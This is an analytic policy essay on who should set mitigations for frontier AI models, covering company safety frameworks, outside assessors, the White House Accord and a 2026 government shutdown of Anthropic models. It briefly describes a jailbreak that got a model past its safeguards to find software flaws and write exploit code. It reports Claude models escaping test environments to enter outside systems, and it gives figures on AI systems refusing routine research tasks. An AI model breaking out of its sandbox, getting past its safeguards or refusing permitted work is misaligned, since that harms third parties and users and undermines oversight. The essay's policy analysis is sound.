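# Who should decide on mitigations for powerful AI models: companies, agencies, scientists, clinicians and cyber-defenders

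## Background: the decisions behind a mitigation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make today's frontier models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many jobs, such as writing software, explaining a blood test and helping to plan an experiment.

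A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance of someone misusing a powerful AI model, or reduces the harm if someone does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that biological weapons and cyberattacks were among the misuses covered most often. Choosing a mitigation requires engineering as well as judgements about virology, medicine, computer security and how much risk the public should bear, and people disagree about who should make those judgements.

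### Why the same ability helps both sides

Knowledge is dual-use when it can be used for both good and harm. Much of biology is dual-use. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) to explain why it finds good and bad uses of its models so hard to tell apart. Computer security is dual-use too, because engineers who want to repair a flaw in a program and intruders who want to exploit it must both find it first.

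Developers could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, casts doubt on whether this is enough. Removing everything that could help an attacker would ruin the model for medicine and security work, and a model can sometimes piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. So in practice much of the ability stays in the model, and developers try to control its use.

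Suppose a student revising for an exam, a clinician treating a feverish poultry worker, and an attacker looking for a place to start all ask an AI model why bird flu spreads so easily among birds and so rarely among people. The answer is in any virology textbook, so blocking it would protect almost nobody. The follow-up questions are harder to handle. The student soon stops asking and the clinician turns to tests and treatment, but the attacker's questions come to resemble a vaccine researcher's, and the wording doesn't show who is asking.

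### Five decisions

Somebody first has to decide what level of ability is too dangerous. Companies call this level a capability threshold, and they require stronger mitigations for models that reach it. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared had such thresholds. One threshold in the late-2025 version of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry was the ability to give novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 provided.

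That comparison matters because it affects how much uplift a developer finds. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available. Help that every chatbot now gives counts as uplift when measured against the tools of 2021, but not when measured against everything available today. A developer that compares its model only with its rivals' current models could therefore find little uplift at every release, even as models across the field become more capable.

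A model above the threshold can still answer most questions safely, so the next decision is which requests to block. Developers often enforce this decision with a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. In Anthropic's version, a blocked request passes to a less capable model, which is known as a fallback. Developers can change what they block quickly. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and has since narrowed the block. In security, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* distinguishes between tasks more finely, allowing users to have the newer model look for flaws in software but not write the code that exploits them.

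Someone must also decide who is exempt from a mitigation. Trusted access programmes give vetted users capabilities that the developer blocks for the public. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all run them. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and released one model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber-defenders and suppliers of critical software. Whoever runs such a programme has to decide whether a university laboratory abroad or a security researcher working alone from home qualifies, and what proof to require.

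A fourth decision is whether to release a model and when to withdraw it. In METR's comparison, nine policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some companies stop release when a model reaches a threshold, while others have a series of thresholds, each requiring its own set of safeguards. Governments can also force a decision, as the United States did in June 2026 when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

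The last decision concerns measures outside the model. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, the physician Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that a model can write a research protocol, but carrying it out takes synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory. He therefore wants more screening at the companies that make DNA to order and at the automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers. In cybersecurity, the equivalent measure is patching, or repairing software flaws before attackers reach them. An AI developer can help with either by sharing information and tools, but it does not run the DNA suppliers or the hospitals whose computers need patching.

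These five decisions depend on one another. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that users can circumvent access controls, classifiers make errors and human review can become perfunctory, so it recommends using several safeguards together. A developer could reasonably let more biology questions through if DNA suppliers screened every order well, but the same classifier setting would be too lax if they screened badly. A company that controls only its own model therefore has to set its classifier while guessing how well everyone else's safeguards work.

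### Questions of fact and questions of value

Risk managers in older industries separate risk analysis from risk evaluation. In risk analysis, they estimate how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. In risk evaluation, they compare that estimate with a preset standard for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues apply the same division to frontier AI, and each of the five decisions includes both steps.

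| Decision | Question of fact | Question of value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | How much more could a novice do with this model than without it? | How small must the chance of a catastrophe be? |
| Blocked requests | How many attackers, and how many honest users, would a given setting stop? | How much lost research and medical help is a given gain in safety worth? |
| Trusted access | How often would vetting let a dangerous person through? | How much proof should honest users have to give, and is it fair to exclude those without an institution? |
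| Release and withdrawal | Could an attacker get the same help elsewhere? | Who should bear the cost of waiting? |
| Measures outside the model | Which barriers would actually stop an attack? | Who pays, and how much delay should customers accept? |

Even the factual questions are hard, because different tests can suggest different levels of danger. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes a test of 322 troubleshooting questions from virology laboratories. Leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22%, novices with an AI model 28%, and the latest models on their own between 55% and 61%. But models provided no significant uplift when the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal experience in biology real laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. Four people in the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five in the group that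 had only the internet.

Explaining how both results can be true requires laboratory experience. One of the trial's authors said that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Active Site published its trial in February 2026, and by August Anthropic had concluded from its own tests that Fable 5, a newer model, could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different models.

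Suppose the facts were settled and (with invented numbers) a stricter classifier would cut the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic from two in ten thousand to one in ten thousand, but would also block five million legitimate medical questions. A virologist could refine the estimate of the epidemic risk, and a hospital doctor could explain how the blocked questions would affect patients. Neither is trained to judge whether the reduction in risk justifies blocking those questions.

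Working biologists have run into this problem. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 61 routine research tasks drawn from published work and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that better detection would not settle what to refuse, since acceptable risk depends on human values. They also read the wide spread as a sign that developers have no consensus on how much research to give up for safety. But most refusals came from filters that seemed to react to alarming words, so some of the difference between companies probably reflects how crude their filters are, which makes the spread weaker evidence of a lack of consensus. Even with a perfect filter, someone would still have to decide what it should refuse. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity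 Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar position for security, and offers a way of assessing requests that organisations can adapt to their own tolerance for risk.

At present companies often make the value choice without stating it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one policy that promised to avoid "severe harm" without defining it and to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without specifying that level. Each capability threshold in the policy therefore served as an unstated risk tolerance. The paper recommends that the company state the maximum risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Outsiders could then at least see the choice and object to it.

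### Who knows what, and who should decide

Four groups hold most of the relevant knowledge. Scientists, especially those who work with pathogens, can judge whether a model's answer removes a real obstacle in the laboratory. Clinicians see how blocked answers harm patients and how outbreaks affect hospitals. Cyber-defenders, who find and repair flaws in systems that others rely on, know what attackers can already do without a frontier model. Policymakers can change the law, spend public money and compel a DNA supplier or a software company to act, and in a democracy they answer to voters for the risks they accept.

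These groups do not automatically talk to one another. In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered fifty experts in Washington. Its *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) lists bridging gaps between the AI and cybersecurity communities as one purpose of the meeting.

The argument for including all four in the decision is strongest when it assumes that everyone is honest and able. Even a developer with excellent staff and no profit motive would not know what happens inside the hospitals and DNA suppliers on which the right setting depends, and it would have no standing to choose how much danger strangers should live with. An agency has better standing, but one with a security remit will hear about attacks more often than about drugs that nobody developed, and one with a health remit will have the opposite bias. On this view, a sound decision needs factual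 judgements from people who know each part of the problem, and a value judgement that the people exposed to the risk have some reason to accept. Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, said of dual-use knowledge about viruses that "we need many voices around the table" (Pickover, *Bird flu poses bigger pandemic threat than AI-generated virus*).

The four groups may be too few. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 270 experts, found that those most vulnerable to AI risks are not those most responsible for addressing them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* assigns the question of acceptable risk to company safety teams, standards bodies, researchers (including ethicists) and affected members of the public.

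Others think one body should decide and take the blame. Some would leave the choice to the developer, which knows its model best and can retrain a classifier within weeks. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 tends toward this approach. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, six American companies signed it, and its commitments are voluntary. Panjabi objects that the Accord leaves the companies largely responsible for defining their own safeguards and for saying when a risk has become serious.

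Others want a single agency with legal power. Their best precedent is aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, not airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points to another model, the American government committee that reviews foreign investments. The committee can bind companies to mitigations, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. When such a body makes a mistake, the public knows whom to hold responsible, which is much less clear when a panel of forty people has voted.

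Experts also disagree, sometimes widely. Barclay's colleague Neil Ferguson, who studies epidemics, thinks that the risks of generative AI advancing too quickly lie mostly outside biosecurity. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a large bioweapon incident was possible within a year. Consulting more experts could produce more disagreement, and there is no established way to resolve it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, found several mechanisms for producing evidence on AI policy but none for forming a scientific consensus.

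The two camps largely agree about consulting experts. An agency can hire virologists, and when Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules for biology questions, it asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. The camps disagree about what should happen when the decision-maker dislikes the advice. If a company or agency may ignore the advice, it still makes the value choice itself. If it must follow the advice, someone has to give the experts that power, and someone has to answer for their mistakes.

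## When companies decide for themselves

Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves, under policies called safety frameworks, which they write and can revise. A framework sets out which dangers the company tests for, which results would count as serious and what the company would do about them. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each breach, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but the companies write the promises that the state enforces.

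### From test to safeguard

A typical framework is built around an if-then rule. Staff work out how someone might cause serious harm with a model, then choose tests that stand in for that danger, such as laboratory troubleshooting questions or a simulated computer network to break into. If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must put stronger safeguards in place and check that they work. If the safeguards fall short, the company is supposed to hold the model back. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original 2023 policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next capability level.

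*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI followed this sequence with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in two of ten attempts, which none of the models the paper lists from before that month had done. OpenAI classified the model as "High" in cybersecurity, added safeguards, opened a trusted access programme and published the results.

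Tests often give no clear answer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help novices create biological threats, but it treated the model as "High" as a precaution. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Google DeepMind, which has a similar threshold, concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. The companies tested different models in different ways, so the results don't show that anyone was careless. But in each case, the developer's own employees decided whether an unclear result should count as reaching the threshold.

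Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, staff experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little to the danger rival models already pose (its "marginal risk").

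Few companies describe their procedure in this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether they had a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Seven scored 0% for internal audit, and it was generally unclear who had the final word or a veto.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anterola and colleagues reproduce the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word for word. The table paraphrases them, with Anthropic's wording updated to July 2026.

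| Company and date of framework | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Upper: ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help for novices creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the full engineering cycle without human help | High: automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: doing the same against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack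 from a general instruction |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift for people with low to medium resources that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale |

OpenAI's thresholds are the oldest of the three. In May 2026 the company published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets Californian and European rules, but OpenAI (2026) described the 2025 *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

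The three lower biological thresholds look alike, since each concerns people with modest skills or resources. They work differently, though. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm would follow, so one model could cross the first and not the second. Anthropic does not specify in advance which test results would count. (Anterola and colleagues propose converting all such thresholds into expected harm, so that outsiders could compare them.)

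In April 2026, Anthropic's upper biological threshold covered models that gave "significant help" to expert-backed teams making weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month, it acknowledged that this wording, read literally, already described many models. It judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading didn't match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. It did so in May. A model now crosses the threshold if it lets a well-funded team do without one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is more precise, and anyone who writes rules can later find that one was badly drafted. But a regulated firm that had broken the literal terms of a rule would not normally get to rewrite it.

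Anthropic's 2025 policy recognised a possible serious risk in cybersecurity but left the threshold for later. The rewrite of February 2026 dropped the category, and the July version still has no cyber threshold. The gap mattered in April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. That month the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model completed the 32-step attack in three attempts out of ten. A later evaluation raised that to six, compared with two for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was "High" by OpenAI's definition, but no rule in Anthropic's policy applied to it. Anthropic still restricted the model to selected defenders and software suppliers. But without a threshold, outsiders couldn't predict what the company would do, and they couldn't have pointed to a broken promise if it had released the model to everyone.

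### Four arguments against leaving it there

Companies have a conflict of interest, because delay costs them money. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays reports that Anthropic's share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report doesn't establish that money was the motive.

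Companies do sometimes delay their own plans for safety reasons. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic held back a new model and limited its own employees' use of it while it built better protections. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could make confident safety decisions.

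Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's judgement is sound or merely convenient. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year, including tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and concludes that the lapses posed minimal risk. The disclosure was candid and the conclusion may well be right, but the company was assessing its own conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve frameworks overall scores between 8% and 34%, and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Those scores measure written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than it has promised.

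A second argument applies even to an unbiased company. The developer collects the revenue from a release, while most of the harm from an epidemic or a hospital shutdown would fall on people who had never bought its product. Economists call this an externality, and they expect a firm to take too much risk when others bear the losses. Small examples have already occurred. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered, without authorisation, the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in its tests.

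Competition can push developers to loosen their thresholds. If one developer adopts a looser threshold than its rivals, it can release sooner and refuse fewer requests, so the others lose customers unless they follow. Each can then argue, correctly, that its own model adds little danger because a comparable one is already on sale. Anterola and colleagues warn of such a race to the bottom, and note that developers can join it more easily when outsiders can't compare their thresholds.

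The companies' policies are good evidence that they feel this pressure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has written that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection.

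Anthropic has a serious reason for its change. If a careful developer stops alone, it argues, the least careful one sets the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company still promises to delay as needed when it clearly leads the field, or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. But both promises cover only models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. A model that was dangerous solely because of what it could do in biology or cybersecurity would trigger neither, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and thinks it ultimately rests on trust.

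Anthropic itself concludes in the policy that third parties should probably govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Its November delay shows that a company can wait six weeks on its own, but this is weak evidence about what it would do if a rival were taking its customers for a year.

The last of the four arguments is about knowledge. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages and find that existing tests mostly cover the stages where the obstacle is a lack of information. Several stages that depend on hands-on skill have no agreed tests for AI. In the Active Site trial, access to AI gave novices no significant advantage in a real laboratory, which suggests that written tests can miss a lot. In cybersecurity, a developer choosing who gets access needs to know how often identity checks let the wrong person through and how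 often criminals take over a vetted user's account. Anterola and colleagues find that these figures, where they are public at all, are scattered across standards bodies, certification laboratories and security reports.

A lack of expertise is the easiest of the four problems for a company to fix, because it can hire virologists and security specialists or pay for their advice. Hiring doesn't help with the other three. A virologist hired by the company has the same employer as the other people making the decision, and the people exposed to the risk still have no say.

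### What the companies can reply

A developer knows its model better than anyone else does, and defenders of the present arrangement can cite this as a reason to let companies decide. The developer has the unreleased versions, the training records and the logs of how people use the model. But its advantage exists partly because companies keep the information to themselves. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that material the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which has led to disputes with evaluators over redactions. Giving outsiders better access would reduce the developer's advantage.

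Companies can also act quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert advice. Few public bodies could match that speed, which is probably the best argument for leaving at least the emergency decisions with developers. The same freedom lets a company loosen its rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes tightened oversight (one gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers), but no outsider could have blocked changes that weakened it.

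Companies also have reason to be careful because they could be blamed. A company whose model contributes to a disaster would lose customers and face lawsuits. John Strand, who owns a security firm, made this point in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, describing models that go rogue as a business risk. The incentive is real for harms that investigators can trace to a product. It is weaker for a catastrophe whose damages exceed the company's assets, and for an attack in which nobody can establish what the model contributed. California's fines add little, since they apply only when a developer breaks its own framework, and a developer can reduce that risk by promising less.

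In October 2026 Altman took the view that some harm is worth accepting for the technology's benefits. The general principle is hard to dispute. Society accepts some deaths from cars and medicines, and a classifier strict enough to block every attacker would also block many doctors. But the principle leaves open how much harm is acceptable and who should suffer it. OpenAI earns more if the accepted level of harm is high, which is a reason for someone other than its chief executive to set that level.

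### What the White House Accord adds

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, keeps the decision inside the company and puts more people in a position to check it. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

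- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

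On paper, this would be an improvement for many developers, given how few of the twelve frameworks provided for internal audit or a risk officer. But the auditor's job is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could confirm that a classifier blocks exactly what its designers wanted and still have no mandate to ask whether it should block more or less. The four layers include no common capability threshold and no level of acceptable risk.

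The Accord leaves much else to the signatories. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, although the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the voluntary Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Accord but called it only "a start".

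### Who the outside assessors are

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what was removed.

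METR is in the highest of three tiers. Assessors in the middle tier see less but can also publish without permission, while those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In October, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, on testing models. By the end of November, Johnson described METR, SecureBio and Accenture as all having "employee-like access". Either Anthropic had expanded the arrangement in six weeks, or that description overlooks the differences between the tiers.

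OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Security professionals disagreed about how much such access can achieve. Strand welcomed Anthropic's announcement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, another security company, told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, and Krell replied that those examiners come in teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own examiners.

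The assessors come from a narrow range of professions. METR and OpenAI's three other assessors specialise in testing AI systems or studying how they work internally, and Faculty is also an AI business. They are well placed to notice when a model is hiding an ability or a monitoring system has gaps. SecureBio is the only named organisation that specialises in biological threats, and it started with the least access and the weakest right to publish. None of the organisations represents clinicians, and none mainly defends hospitals or power companies from intruders, though individual employees may have done such work.

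Anthropic requires reviewers of its Risk Reports to have significant experience of testing AI for dangerous abilities and no financial ties to the company. It may divide a report among reviewers by subject, but it does not require any of them to know virology, medicine or network defence. A biological danger does not oblige Anthropic to seek a review. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust requests it, or if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information.

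Even the best-placed assessor has no power over a company's release decision. If METR published a damning account of a new Claude model, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether to release it.

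## When one government agency decides

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department overruled a developer's decision to release a model. It gave the order on security grounds, about a day after a warning reached the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

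Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for helping defenders secure important software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the date several times and that the government had not objected.

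Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

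Officials spent hours on 12 June asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to comply, but no details of the threat. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction. It also reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

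NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* names the officials involved in the talks, including Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, an under secretary of commerce and several White House staff. None came from a health agency. The government had heard from Amazon and other companies, but independent cyber-defenders mostly gave their opinions afterwards, in the press and in an open letter.

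The Commerce Department relied on export control law, which usually governs the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He cited a provision allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and another concerning items that might reach foreign military-intelligence services.

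Mayer Brown considers the use of both provisions novel. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

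### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic said that the jailbreak gave attackers almost no additional help. Amazon's researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the demonstration code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If those tests were sound, Anthropic was right about this jailbreak.

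The tests were Anthropic's own, but some outside specialists agreed with its conclusion. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model what any defender would ask. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness.

Officials had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from those rivals. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, so the public version depended heavily on its safeguards. One official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. A US official also said that the government had run its own tests. Another person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude and said the company could have avoided the order by pausing access while it fixed the problem. Fortune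 (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, similarly said in public that Amodei had refused to act and that the administration had issued the controls reluctantly.

Officials may have had a more urgent reason to act. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That could have justified acting within hours, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company.

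Anthropic and Moussouris were judging how much this jailbreak exposed, while officials also had to consider what the next one might expose. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) conceded that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers could hardly release anything.

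On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Soon after the shutdown, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) observed that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not judge the threat.

### The repair and its costs

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. Two agencies said the changes weren't good enough: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence. Anthropic then made more changes. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The AZB's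 *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security for future models and to report malicious use, and that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and it continued to do so after the shutdown ended. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the classifier added very little safety, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

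Fable 5's users lost access to the model for almost three weeks. The defenders in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the project's foreign members were still waiting to get it back at the end of June. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how many flaws went unpatched or how much work users lost, so it is hard to compare the harm the order caused with whatever danger it averted.

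Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, its next model, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. One person told Axios that the United States now had a "de-facto licensing regime".

### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the same kind of problem. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's summary, says the order gave three bodies 60 days to design the process: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. They had to develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's advanced cyber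 abilities, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

The director of the NSA makes the final decision about each model. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. The government also helps the developer choose the trusted partners, who receive the model before everyone else.

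The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement anyway, under a different law. A developer could therefore follow the voluntary process, release its model and still receive such a letter a few days later.

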